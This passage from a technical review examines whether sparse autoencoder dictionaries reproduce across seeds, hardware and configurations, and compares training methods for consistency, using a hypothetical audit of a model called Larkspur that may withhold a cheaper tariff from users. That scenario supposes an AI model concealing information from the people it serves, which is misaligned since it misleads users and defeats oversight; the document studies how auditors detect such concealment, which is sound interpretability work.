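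Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking on Pythia 160M, where TopK reached a PW-MCC of 0.80 and standard ReLU SAEs scored lower. They had tuned every design for the highest consistency between runs and did not hold the number of active features equal. Their ReLU dictionaries also contained many features that almost never activated, which lowered the average. Both studies that favour ReLU used GPT-2, so an auditor of another model can't assume that ReLU will be more stable.

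The evidence on the number of active features is more consistent. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all found that TopK dictionaries agree less when more features are active per token. In Pythia 70M, the stable share was 64% with 64 active features, 56% with 128 and 3.4% with 256. With 256 active features, 69% of all features had stopped activating, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable. That model's activation vectors have 512 numbers, so a code with 256 active features is hardly sparse.

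Width has no such consistent effect. Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries overlapped less, but in the table, quadrupling the width raised the unstable share from 6% to 47% on one layer of Pythia and more than halved it on an early layer of GPT-2. Larger models do not always give less stable dictionaries either, since stability was higher on Gemma 2 2B than on the much smaller GPT-2. The low figure for Llama 3 8B could come from the model, a dictionary four times as wide as the main Pythia one, or both.

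All these figures may overstate how closely dictionaries from different seeds agree. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues trained every seed on the same data in the same order, so their runs differed only in the initial weights. Lim and colleagues warn that a shared order probably makes features easier to match. Two audit teams that shuffle their data separately should expect somewhat less agreement.

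### A loss with many solutions

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to a non-convex loss. A loss is convex if averaging the parameters of any two solutions gives a loss no higher than the average of their two losses. Swapping the positions of two features in a trained SAE, such as one for percent signs and one for legal citations, gives a second SAE with the same loss. But averaging the parameters of the two SAEs turns both features into the same blend, which raises the loss because the averaged SAE rebuilds activation vectors less accurately. Good solutions are therefore separated by regions of higher loss, and the starting weights determine which solution a run reaches.

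Dictionaries at different local minima of the training loss contain different features, not just the same ones in another order. Non-convexity explains how this can happen, but not which features will differ or why so many do. Paulo and Belrose note that one might have expected more overlap between separate solutions than they found.

Dictionaries differ partly because several solutions are equally good. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, point out that many concepts seem to occupy a continuous shape in activation space rather than a single direction. An SAE can represent such a shape with a small group of features that together span it, or many features that each cover part of it.

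Suppose a model represents the hour of the day as 24 evenly spaced points on a circle, which lies in a plane. One run covers the plane with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Another uses 60, 180 and 300 degrees. In either run, every point is a sum of at most two directions with non-negative weights, so both dictionaries reconstruct all the hours exactly. But each direction in one run is 60 degrees from the nearest direction in the other, a cosine similarity of 0.5. With a matching threshold of 0.7, the runs share none of these features, even though they cover the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues call this basis ambiguity, where a basis is a set of directions that can be combined to produce every point in a space.

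They tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one two-dimensional plane. Each activation vector was the sum of eight features. They trained TopK SAEs on this data from several seeds. The 80 general features reappeared in nearly every run and matched the true directions almost perfectly. The 20 in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25 and matched their true directions poorly, but the planes that different runs learned for them were more alike than expected by chance.

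All 20 of those features were real. The SAEs found the plane containing them but failed to separate them, so an auditor should not conclude from a feature's instability that the model has nothing there. Gerasimov and colleagues partially recovered the 20 directions by taking vectors in which exactly one unstable feature was active, subtracting the contribution of the stable features and clustering the remainders. This required knowing how many features to look for, which nobody knows for a real model.

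The evidence from GPT-2 itself is weaker. Gerasimov and colleagues measured how many dimensions a group of features occupies by its effective rank:

$$\text{ER} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Here the $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of the matrix whose columns are the features' directions. They measure the group's spread along each of its main axes. A group spread equally along $n$ axes has an effective rank of $n$. The unstable features had an effective rank of 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large groups of stable features.

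They then checked whether different seeds put their unstable features in the same region. They took the $r$ main axes of the unstable features from one seed, $a$, and computed how much of the unstable features from another seed, $s$, lies along them:

$$\text{EV}^{(a \to s)}(r) = \frac{\|\mathbf{P}^{(a)}_r \mathbf{X}^{(s)}\|_F^2}{\|\mathbf{X}^{(s)}\|_F^2}$$

where the columns of $\mathbf{X}^{(s)}$ are the directions from seed $s$ and $\mathbf{P}^{(a)}_r$ projects them onto the axes from seed $a$. The axes from one seed worked almost as well for another seed's features as that seed's own axes. A classifier that had learned to recognise unstable features by their directions in one run also did about equally well on another.

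An effective rank of 59% to 65% corresponds to roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, far more than the two in a plane. A random 450-dimensional subspace would capture 59% of an average direction's squared length, so part of the overlap is expected from the subspace's size alone. The region could consist of many small planes, each with its own ambiguity, but these measurements don't show that it does. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not proved that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

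Lim and colleagues found that crowded features were more likely to recur, which fits the account less well. They measured crowding by how close a feature's direction is to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They had expected crowded regions to be less stable because they would leave more freedom to choose a basis. Matched features activated on largely the same tokens (a median correlation of 0.90), while the next-closest candidates did not (0.03 or less), which is good evidence that the features that recur are the same features. It is weaker evidence about how the unstable ones arise, and closeness to ten neighbours does not measure how many dimensions a region has.

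A different theory holds that there may be one correct dictionary. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation vector is the sum of at most $K$ out of $M$ fixed directions, and that the data contain a rich enough mix of combinations. They prove that, under these assumptions, only one dictionary with the same $M$ and $K$, up to reordering, can rebuild every vector exactly. A smaller dictionary can rebuild every vector exactly only by using at least twice as many features on some inputs.

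The proof also requires that no small group of directions comes close to cancelling out. Three directions in one plane always break this condition, because some weighted sum of them is zero. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the 20 features in the plane, so the artificial experiment doesn't contradict it. Song and colleagues rely on a similar condition when they argue that TopK SAEs can in principle agree. How many of a real model's features meet the condition is still an open question.

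Real dictionaries are also probably much smaller than $M$. For these, Peng and colleagues prove that a well-trained SAE with $m$ features approximately recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i \geq C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

where $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which the feature is active, $C$ is a constant, and the features are numbered from the most common to the rarest. Common features should therefore appear in every dictionary, and a larger dictionary should add rarer ones. On two models that turn texts into vectors, about 70% of the features in an SAE of 4,096 had a match in every one of five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different texts still shared 26% to 59% of their features.

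*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) had reached a less hopeful conclusion. Larger SAEs contained information that smaller ones missed, as Peng and colleagues would expect. But many features of a larger SAE broke down into combinations of features from a smaller one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that larger SAEs approach a set of indivisible features. Peng and colleagues reply that allowing too few active features per token may be part of the problem. If they are right, two teams could agree by training large enough dictionaries with the right sparsity, but nobody has shown this for dictionaries trained on a chat model with different seeds.

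### What unstable features contribute

Unstable features matter less to the model's predictions on average. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this by masking features, which means setting them to zero before the SAE rebuilds the vector. They masked either $N$ stable features or $4N$ unstable ones, chosen at random, and repeated each draw ten times. Unstable features were active on only 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, but the fourfold difference in number more than made up for this. The researchers then put the rebuilt vector back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token. Masking the $4N$ unstable features made predictions only slightly worse, while masking the $N$ stable ones made them much worse. The variance explained followed the same pattern.

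This may be because many unstable features respond to fragments of spelling, such as words that start with "Tro", and the model can probably do without most of these. Among features with reliable labels, the word "substring" appears in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32%, respectively.

This reassures an auditor only a little, because the masking test averages over many features and a lot of ordinary text. Suppose Team A's "withholding information" feature is active on one token in 100,000, and removing it raises the prediction loss on each of those tokens by 5. The average loss would rise by 0.00005, too little to notice, even if the feature determines whether Larkspur mentions the cheaper tariff. The test was also run on GPT-2, which had no hidden objective to find, and it drew its features at random, whereas an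 audit picks out one feature because it separates the suspicious cases from the rest.

Safety-relevant features may well be among the less reproducible ones, because they are likely to be rare. When Song and colleagues matched two TopK dictionaries for Pythia 160M, the rarest features, active on fewer than three tokens per million, had an average cosine of 0.51 with their matches, compared with 0.96 for the most common features. Both groups were small (127 and 33 features), but the average rose steadily with frequency across the groups in between.

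Their experiments with artificial data suggest a reason. When a dictionary was too small to hold everything, the number of features for a group of concepts grew as the group's frequency raised to the power of about 1.4, so a group that is ten times rarer would get about 25 times fewer features. The scoring rule that Cywiński and colleagues used to find hidden knowledge is designed to favour rare features, so it tends to pick less reproducible ones. Song and colleagues list better consistency for rare but potentially critical features as an open problem.

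A feature that appears in only one run can still be easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose found that features shared by more seeds had better labels on average, but that many features from a single seed also had good ones. One of these single-seed features responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label predicted where it would activate with a score of 0.87 out of 1, though its cosine similarity to its assigned partner in the other run was only 0.10. Team A's feature could likewise have a clear label and a real effect on the replies but no counterpart in Team B's dictionary. Team B's "no" would then be weak evidence that Larkspur is concealing nothing, because it would reflect what the dictionary happened to contain.

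## What pinned seeds and published training configurations reproduce

Team B could try to settle the disagreement by training a new dictionary with Team A's seed. If this reproduced Team A's dictionary, Team B would find the "withholding information" feature and change its verdict to yes. But the seed alone may not reproduce the dictionary, and even if it does, Team B's new verdict adds no evidence about Larkspur.

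### The contents of a training configuration

The seed is one of the settings in the training configuration, which lists everything chosen for a dictionary's training run. Released dictionaries trained with the SAELens library come with a settings file that others can copy, according to the library's training guide, Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*. To train the same dictionary again, a team has to keep everything in this table the same.

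| What to fix | What it determines |
|---|---|
| Audited model: revision, layer, numerical precision | The activation vectors that the SAE trains on |
| Text: dataset, order, passage length, number of tokens | Which vectors the SAE receives, and when |
| Activation sampling: buffer size, shuffling seed | Which vectors share a batch |
| Normalisation | The scale of the vectors, and so the balance between reconstruction and sparsity |
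| Initialisation: seed, distribution, scale | The starting weights |
| SAE design: width, sparsity rule and its strength | The kinds of dictionary that training can reach |
| Optimiser: batch size, learning rate, schedules | The size and direction of each update |
| Dead features: when and how training restarts them | New starting directions partway through the run |
| Code version, libraries, type and number of GPUs | Default settings, rounding and random numbers |

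Some training settings are easy to miss. SAELens keeps 100 features active in a TopK dictionary by default, so a configuration file that lists only the team's changes is incomplete without the code version. The example settings in OpenMOSS's *Train Sparse Autoencoders*, a guide from the group behind the Llama Scope dictionaries, include a seed for shuffling the activations but none for the starting weights. OpenMOSS also recommends searching for the weight scale that gives the lowest initial loss on real activations, which makes the starting weights depend on the data as well as the seed.

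Even a detailed configuration can leave gaps. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models. They used the Adam optimiser with batches of 4,096 vectors, raised the learning rate to 0.00007 over the first 1,000 steps, and raised the sparsity penalty from zero over the first 50,000. They drew the decoder directions at random, scaled them to length 1 and copied them into the encoder. But the paper describes the text for the base models only as coming from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining text, and its account of the initialisation gives no seed. An outsider could use this information to train a similar dictionary but could not reproduce the original exactly.

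### Why the same seed can give different weights

Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

A GPU splits a long sum among many parallel units and then combines the partial sums. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *CertiSum* that the order of addition depends on how the software divides the work among GPUs and within each one. The software also chooses between kernels (GPU routines for the same operation), sometimes by timing them, and different kernels add in different orders. When Rhyner and colleagues repeated a training run of an 8-billion-parameter model on two GPUs, they got the same result bit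 for bit. On four GPUs, some of the model's next-token predictions differed before training had started. With 4-bit numbers, 18 times as many predictions changed as with 16-bit numbers.

This affects an SAE twice, first when the audited model computes the activation vectors and again when the SAE trains on them. A single GPU will usually repeat its results, but *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that two types of GPU may run different kernels. Fixing the order of addition would not be enough, because the matrix units in GPUs hold partial sums in internal formats that vary with the hardware (*Hawkeye*, 2026). If the two teams run Larkspur on different GPUs, their SAEs will probably train on slightly different vectors, starting with the first batch.

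Random numbers can cause a much larger difference than rounding. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) note in *OPEN-1B* that the same seed gives different random numbers on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU. On an NVIDIA GPU, the sequence can also depend on how the software splits the work. Two teams using seed 1 could therefore start from unrelated weights, and their runs would differ as much as runs with different seeds. Donaghy and colleagues solve this with a generator that computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. A simpler solution is to publish the starting weights.

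Small differences may grow during training. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites Summers and Dinneen, who found that changing a single bit of a network's initial parameters led to a vastly different final model. They did not study SAEs, which have only two matrices and may be less sensitive. But TopK has a hard cutoff, so a rounding difference can swap the 64th and 65th largest features for a token. A team can measure the effect by training twice with the same starting weights on different hardware and matching the features.

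### Deterministic training and its cost

PyTorch's documentation page *Reproducibility* (2026) does not guarantee identical results across releases, individual code changes or platforms, even with identical seeds. PyTorch's deterministic mode replaces operations whose results can vary, or stops with an error if it has no replacement. This helps repeated runs match within one environment, but not across environments.

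AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the company's Primus training software, distinguishes seeded runs, which add little overhead, from bitwise-deterministic runs, which also require slower kernels and turning off automatic tuning. Its checklist includes using the same software container, the same number of GPUs and the same division of work among them. The deterministic settings may still not be enough. When AMD tested its software on DeepSeek-V4, a large language model, it found two groups of kernels that those settings did not control and that made repeated runs differ. The practical test is therefore to run the training twice and compare the results.

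The slowdown depends on how different the machines may be. Rhyner and colleagues compare several systems, three of which appear below.

| System | What can change without changing the result | Reported slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core | Nothing: repeated runs on the same setup | 2% |
| CertiSum | Number of GPUs, and AMD or NVIDIA hardware | 11.8% to 60.5% |
| OPEN-1B | Ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs | 5.2 to 6.8 times the runtime |

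These figures have different baselines, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Rhyner and colleagues compared CertiSum with inexact 4-bit training, and checked that results were identical over runs of only 200 steps. Donaghy and colleagues compared OPEN-1B with optimised 16-bit PyTorch training.

All three systems train language models, which take far more compute than an SAE. Decode Research estimates that training a decent SAE for a real language model usually takes a few hours on a single GPU. A sixfold slowdown would turn a six-hour run into a day and a half, which would probably be acceptable for an audit. Using a single GPU also avoids differences in how the work is divided among several. However, OpenMOSS notes that computing the activations takes most of the training time, so the audited model has to run deterministically too. A team could instead compute the activation vectors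 once and save them, but a billion vectors of 4,096 numbers at 16-bit precision take up about 8 terabytes.

### Checking someone else's training run

OPEN-1B shows how a third party can check that a model came from the declared data and code. Donaghy and colleagues trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters and published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. A hash is a short fingerprint of the weights that changes if any bit changes. To check a step, an auditor

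1. loads the published weights from before the step,
2. rebuilds the batches that each GPU in the original cluster received,
3. computes each GPU's share of the update in turn on one machine, adding the results in the cluster's order, and
4. applies the update and compares the new hash with the published one.

Checking the whole run on one machine would take too long, so many auditors each check some of the steps. An SAE, however, is small enough for one outsider to repeat its whole training run. The method depends on a library that makes the arithmetic match across machines, which is owned by Gensyn, the company where Donaghy and colleagues work.

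*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) takes a different approach, in which the trainer records how it rounded numbers and the auditor follows those records on other hardware. The trainer has to compute in higher precision and store the records, most of which the auditor never uses. Everyone must also trust the auditor, who needs access to the model's weights. The Larkspur teams already have the weights, so they would mainly need extra time and storage.

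A successful check establishes where a dictionary came from. If Team A had secretly trained its dictionary on extra text, for example, the check would fail. A successful check would not show that the declared text was a good choice, or that any of the features describe Larkspur accurately.

### Identical weights, matching features and the same finding

A rerun can match the original in three ways, and each needs a separate check. The weights are identical if their hashes match. The features agree within a tolerance if most of them have close counterparts in the original, ideally with the same effects when ablated. The finding is the same if the whole audit reaches the same conclusion.

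Dictionaries with identical weights have identical features, and they lead to the same verdict if the teams also fix the prompts, the labels and the rest of the analysis. Two dictionaries that match in 95% of their features could still lead to opposite verdicts if one verdict depends on a feature in the other 5%. Dictionaries that share few features could also lead to the same verdict, because different features can cover the same region of activation space. An auditor who reports that a result "reproduced" should therefore say whether they compared weights, features or verdicts.

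### A pinned rerun repeats one random draw

Suppose Team A's "withholding information" feature has a reappearance probability of 0.3. Every exact rerun with seed 1 will contain the feature, but 70% of runs with fresh seeds will miss it. Gerasimov and colleagues treat each run with a fresh seed as an independent draw. The table shows the probability that every rerun contains the feature, with a stable feature for comparison.

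| Number of reruns | Seed 1 again | Fresh seeds, probability 0.3 | Fresh seeds, probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 30% | 95% |
| 5 | 100% | 0.2% | 77% |
| 10 | 100% | 0.0006% | 60% |

Reruns with seed 1 give the same result whether or not the feature is stable across seeds. Ten runs with new seeds are usually enough to distinguish the two cases. If the feature appeared in all ten, its probability of reappearing with a new seed would be above 0.74 with 95% confidence.

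The same argument applies to the verdict. Let $V(s)$ be 1 if the audit returns yes with seed $s$, and 0 otherwise. If Team A claims that its method finds concealment in Larkspur, and not just that it did so once, the claim concerns

$$q = \Pr_s\left[V(s) = 1\right]$$

which is the share of seeds that give a yes. A pinned rerun computes $V(1)$ again and gets 1 whatever $q$ is. Fresh seeds $s_1, \dots, s_n$ give an estimate of $q$:

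$$\hat{q} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} V(s_k)$$

The share $q$ can differ from the probability that any one feature reappears. Runs that lack Team A's feature may contain another one that passes the same tests, so $q$ could be 0.8 even if the feature recurs in only 30% of runs. To estimate $q$, a team has to repeat the whole audit with each new dictionary.

Team A could object that it needs only one good feature. Ablating its feature made more replies mention the cheaper tariff, which is a fact about Larkspur regardless of how Team A found the direction. The objection is fair, and a strong intervention result can support a "yes" even if the feature rarely recurs. But that support comes entirely from the intervention, not from rerunning the training with seed 1. The objection also doesn't help Team B, because its "no" depends on its dictionary containing whatever there is to find.

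Pinning a seed also doesn't show whether a team tried several seeds and reported only the one whose result it liked. Suppose the audit wrongly returns yes for 5% of seeds on a model that conceals nothing. A team that tries ten seeds has a 40% chance of at least one yes, and anyone who reruns the chosen seed will get the same yes. The supplier can prevent this by choosing the seed before the audit starts.

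### How a shared seed can create agreement

A shared seed can also make separate training runs look more alike than independent runs would. Balagansky and colleagues (2024) used the Hungarian algorithm to match features between Gemma Scope dictionaries for neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, and reported positive results. Paulo and Belrose report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them, in personal communication, that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. They conclude that the positive results probably depend on the shared seed.

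Two SAEs of the same size and design can start with identical directions if they share a seed, but would start with different ones if they don't. When the two SAEs are trained on neighbouring layers, their activation vectors are similar because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Training could therefore plausibly move both copies of a starting direction to similar places.

This doesn't show that the matches were spurious. Neighbouring layers may well share features, for the same reason that their activation vectors are similar. The evidence for the seed explanation is a conversation reported by Paulo and Belrose rather than an experiment. A researcher could separate the two explanations by training dictionaries for both layers twice, once with a shared seed and once with different seeds. If the matches were about as good with different seeds, the shared seed would not explain them.

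Dictionaries can share a starting point in other ways. McDougall and colleagues trained their dictionaries for Gemma 3's chat models by starting from the finished dictionaries for the base models and continuing on chat data. This makes the two sets easy to compare, but a feature that appears in both is not an independent discovery. The same problem would arise if Team B kept seed 1 and changed only the text. Both runs would start from the same weights, so their agreement could be higher than two independent teams would get, even though it might look like a replication on new data.

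### What pinning is good for

Pinning is still worth doing because it can expose mistakes. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues describe in *OpGuard* how software bugs and hardware faults can silently corrupt the training of a large model and only show up much later. Developers often look for these errors by comparing the loss between runs, but such overall measures are noisy and reveal little about the cause. If two runs should agree bit for bit, the developer can start looking at the first operation where they differ.

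A rerun can also expose choices that a team forgot or preferred not to report. If Team A restarted dead features but left this out of its configuration, a rerun would give different weights even on the same hardware. A comparison that allows for rounding differences might miss a smaller omission, such as a few extra documents in the training text.

In the Larkspur dispute, pinning lets Team B first repeat Team A's run and confirm that it gets the same dictionary and the same yes verdict. Team B then changes only the seed. If the verdict becomes no, the seed alone is enough to cause the disagreement, and the teams can stop looking for errors in each other's code. Without the exact rerun, they could not rule out an unreported difference as the cause.

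Team A could also send Team B its dictionary. With 16,384 features and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the two matrices take up about 540 megabytes at 32-bit precision. Team B could then reproduce the verdict from the dictionary, which is much easier than retraining. It would still need the pinned configuration to check how Team A made the dictionary.

### Replication with fresh seeds

A published configuration is more useful than a pinned seed because others can change the seed and keep everything else. If Team A publishes its configuration, a third team can train ten dictionaries from ten fresh seeds and run the audit on each. If three of the ten audits return yes, Team A's yes did not come from faulty code, but most runs agree with Team B. With only ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for $q$ is wide, from about 7% to 65%.

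To isolate the effect of the seed, outsiders need every part of the configuration, including the training text. Anyone who follows the Gemma Scope 2 recipe without the original text changes both the data and the seed, and cannot tell which caused a difference. McDougall and colleagues partly make up for this by releasing dictionaries trained with additional seeds at four layers of each model, though only for one combination of width and number of active features.

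The estimate of $q$ also applies only to the published configuration. If the dictionary is too narrow to hold a rare feature, most fresh seeds will miss it, and the ten runs may agree on a negative verdict that a wider dictionary would have changed. Teams that want to know whether a finding survives other reasonable choices must also vary the width, the sparsity rule and the text. The published configuration makes this easier because they can change one setting at a time and see which one changes the verdict.

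## Training methods that make independent runs agree

A published configuration lets anyone estimate the share of seeds that give a "yes" about Larkspur but doesn't change that share, whereas a better training method might. If every seed led to nearly the same dictionary, teams that also fixed the rest of the analysis would nearly always reach the same verdict.

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should design SAEs for this kind of consistency and report it routinely, as they already do with reconstruction. Labelling features takes a lot of work, and a team can reuse its labels only if the same features return in the next run. Researchers who steer or ablate a feature also assume that it is more than an accident of one run. Song and colleagues answer critics who think consistency is unattainable by citing TopK's PW-MCC of 0.80 on Pythia 160M, which it reached without any mechanism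 for aligning the runs. They tell those who find single-run features good enough that such features may be adequate for exploration, but that a claim about safety needs a measured level of stability.

They also found that features with similar directions get similar labels. A language model rated the similarity of two labels at 8.3 out of 10 on average when the features' cosine was above 0.58, and at 1.7 when it was below about 0.11. But about one pair in six had a cosine below 0.58, so many features lacked a good counterpart even though the average cosine was 0.80.

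### Identifiability

A statistical model is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its parameters. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, apply this idea to SAEs. Suppose two independent training runs on unlimited data from the same source produce encoders $\mathbf{f}$ and $\mathbf{f}'$ and dictionaries $\mathbf{D}$ and $\mathbf{D}'$. The SAE is nearly identifiable if there is a matrix $\Pi$, which may only reorder features and flip their signs, such that

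$$\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) - \Pi\,\mathbf{f}'(\mathbf{x})\|_2 \leq \epsilon_z \quad\text{and}\quad \|\mathbf{D} - \mathbf{D}'\Pi^{\top}\| \leq \epsilon_D$$

for almost every activation vector $\mathbf{x}$. The definition sets no limit on the tolerances $\epsilon_z$ and $\epsilon_D$, so it is only informative when they are small.

The definition includes the codes because two SAEs can share a dictionary and still activate different features. Nelson and colleagues prove this with a dictionary that has too many directions in one plane. Suppose the dictionary contains $\mathbf{d}_1 = (1, 0)$, $\mathbf{d}_2 = (0, 1)$, $\mathbf{d}_3 = (0.89, 0.45)$ and $\mathbf{d}_4 = (0.45, 0.89)$. The vector $(1, 1)$ equals $\mathbf{d}_1 + \mathbf{d}_2$ and also about $0.75\,\mathbf{d}_3 + 0.75\,\mathbf{d}_4$. One encoder could use the first sum and another the second. They would reconstruct the vector equally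 well but have no active feature in common. Teams A and B could therefore count different numbers of tariff questions above the threshold, even with identical dictionaries.

Nelson and colleagues also prove that two runs must nearly agree if both reconstruct the data accurately, the data are varied enough, and directions that are active together are close to perpendicular. When they later checked the proof by computer, they found that their assumption about varied data was too weak and replaced it. The theorem guarantees full agreement only as the reconstruction error approaches zero, which does not happen in real SAEs.

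### What each method changes

The identifiable SAE (iSAE) of Nelson and colleagues changes TopK in two ways. It keeps the $k$ activations that are largest in absolute value, a rule called AbsTopK, so a single feature can do the work of two that point in opposite directions. It also penalises overlap among a set $S$ of features that are likely to be active together. With directions of length 1, the penalty is

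$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \neq j \in S} \cos^2(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)$$

which is zero when the directions are all perpendicular. A variant, iSAE-ME, computes the code in five steps instead of one.

*Beyond SAEs* introduces Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), which has no encoder. For each batch of activation vectors, training repeats three steps:

1. Hold the dictionary fixed and search, separately for each vector, for the non-negative code $\mathbf{a}$ that minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}\|\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{a}\|_1$.
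2. Keep the features that this search selected and refit their activations without the $\lambda$ term, which makes them too small.
3. Update the dictionary to improve reconstruction, with a penalty on features that are active together and point in similar directions.

ConSDL is based on the idea that an encoder's single pass gives inaccurate codes, and that training on these codes makes the learned directions less accurate. On artificial data with 3,072 true features, replacing a trained TopK encoder's codes with searched ones raised their correlation with the true codes from 0.862 to 0.947. With 12,288 true features, the correlation stayed at 0.023 because the dictionary itself was wrong. Searching for better codes after training could not fix the dictionary, so ConSDL searches throughout training.

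*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* studies the effect of adding a small multiple of the squared weights to the loss. In the paper's language-model experiments, the decoder directions have a fixed length of 1, so the penalty affects only the encoder. Features that contribute little to reconstruction tend to shrink towards zero.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict where directions can point. In their relaxed version, the dictionary, with one direction per row, is

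$$\mathbf{D} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{C} + \boldsymbol{\Lambda}$$

where the rows of $\mathbf{C}$ are 32,000 cluster centres computed from the activation vectors. The entries of $\mathbf{W}$ are non-negative and each row sums to 1, so each row of $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{C}$ is a weighted average of cluster centres. Training adjusts only $\mathbf{W}$ and the small correction $\boldsymbol{\Lambda}$.

The ordered SAEs of Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, give each feature a rank. Their loss averages the reconstruction error over many cutoffs $\ell$, where the SAE may use only its first $\ell$ features:

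$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:\ell}\|_2^2$$

The features that help most should therefore move to the front. Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design, use the same idea with only a few cutoffs. Since matching ignores position, a fixed order helps an auditor only if it also makes the directions more repeatable.

Wang and colleagues state a theorem that their loss recovers the true features exactly, from most to least frequent, under conditions that make the sparse code unique. The theorem also needs an assumption about the sizes of the features' activations. If one feature has an activation of 1 on 60% of inputs and a perpendicular one has an activation of 10 on the other 40%, putting the rarer feature first gives a much lower loss at the first cutoff, so the order would not follow frequency.

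### Gains between seeds and what they cost

The table compares each method with TopK, except for ordered SAEs, which Wang and colleagues compared with Matryoshka SAEs. "Matched cosine" is the average decoder cosine after one-to-one matching.

| Method | Model | Agreement between seeds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight regularisation | Pythia 70M | Live features that meet the strict rule: under 2% to about 35% | About 90% of features die |
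| iSAE | Pythia 160M | Matched cosine: 0.813 to 0.858 | Reconstruction error rises from 0.166 to 0.179 |
| ConSDL | Pythia 160M | Matched cosine: 0.74 to 0.85 | Similar reconstruction, up to ten times the training time |
| ConSDL | GPT-2 small | Matched cosine: 0.77 to 0.88 | As above |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | DINOv2 (images) | Matched cosine: 0.542 to 0.927 | Variance explained falls from 89.5% to 89.3% |
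| Ordered SAE | Gemma 2 2B | Higher for leading features, lower on average | Slightly worse reconstruction |

ConSDL has the best evidence on language models. Across two language and two image models, its dictionary consistency was 17.6% higher than the average of six other SAE designs, and its code consistency (the correlation between matched features' activations) was 35.9% higher. Both averages include Matryoshka SAEs, which scored far below the rest on dictionary consistency. Over the best alternative on each measure, the gains were 1.9% for dictionaries and 13.3% for codes. On Pythia 160M, ConSDL scored 0.8% below the best alternative for dictionaries and 1.1% above it for codes, so most of its advantage came from the other models.

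The comparison also favoured ConSDL slightly. For ConSDL and ReLU SAEs, the researchers tried several sparsity penalties and picked the one with the highest dictionary consistency multiplied by the share of usable features, whereas they set the sparsity of the TopK designs directly. However, the seeds changed the order of the data as well as the starting weights, which is a harder test than most earlier studies used. The language models had only 124 and 162 million parameters, and the paper leaves open whether the gains would hold for models with billions.

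The results for iSAE give little support to its new penalty. On Pythia 160M, AbsTopK alone reached a matched cosine of 0.873, and adding the penalty lowered it to 0.858. The overlap between the sets of active features was 0.398 for TopK, 0.631 for AbsTopK and 0.526 for iSAE. iSAE-ME had the lowest reconstruction error, 0.148, but its matched cosine of 0.797 was below that of plain TopK. It had reached 0.999 on artificial data, so that result did not predict its performance on real activations well. *Beyond SAEs* reports a code consistency of only 0.43 for iSAE on Pythia 160M, compared with 0.69 for TopK. The two papers measured the codes differently and trained on different layers, but an auditor should not assume that iSAE makes activations more repeatable.

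The gain from weight regularisation looks large because it is measured as a share of the surviving features. With 40 active features per token, regularisation cut the number of live features from 16,384 to 1,699, while the number of strictly shared features rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. The researchers suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, but they did not train a small unregularised one for comparison. The unregularised SAEs were also unusually inconsistent. Fewer than 10% of their features had a nearest match above 0.7, whereas Lim and colleagues counted 64% as stable on Pythia 70M with a different training setup.

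In a sample of 300 surviving features, only 185 received a valid label, compared with all 300 sampled from the unregularised SAE. Among features with valid labels, steering worked in 13.0% of attempts with regularisation and 6.3% without. Audits that find features by their labels could benefit from this higher success rate, provided the relevant feature survives.

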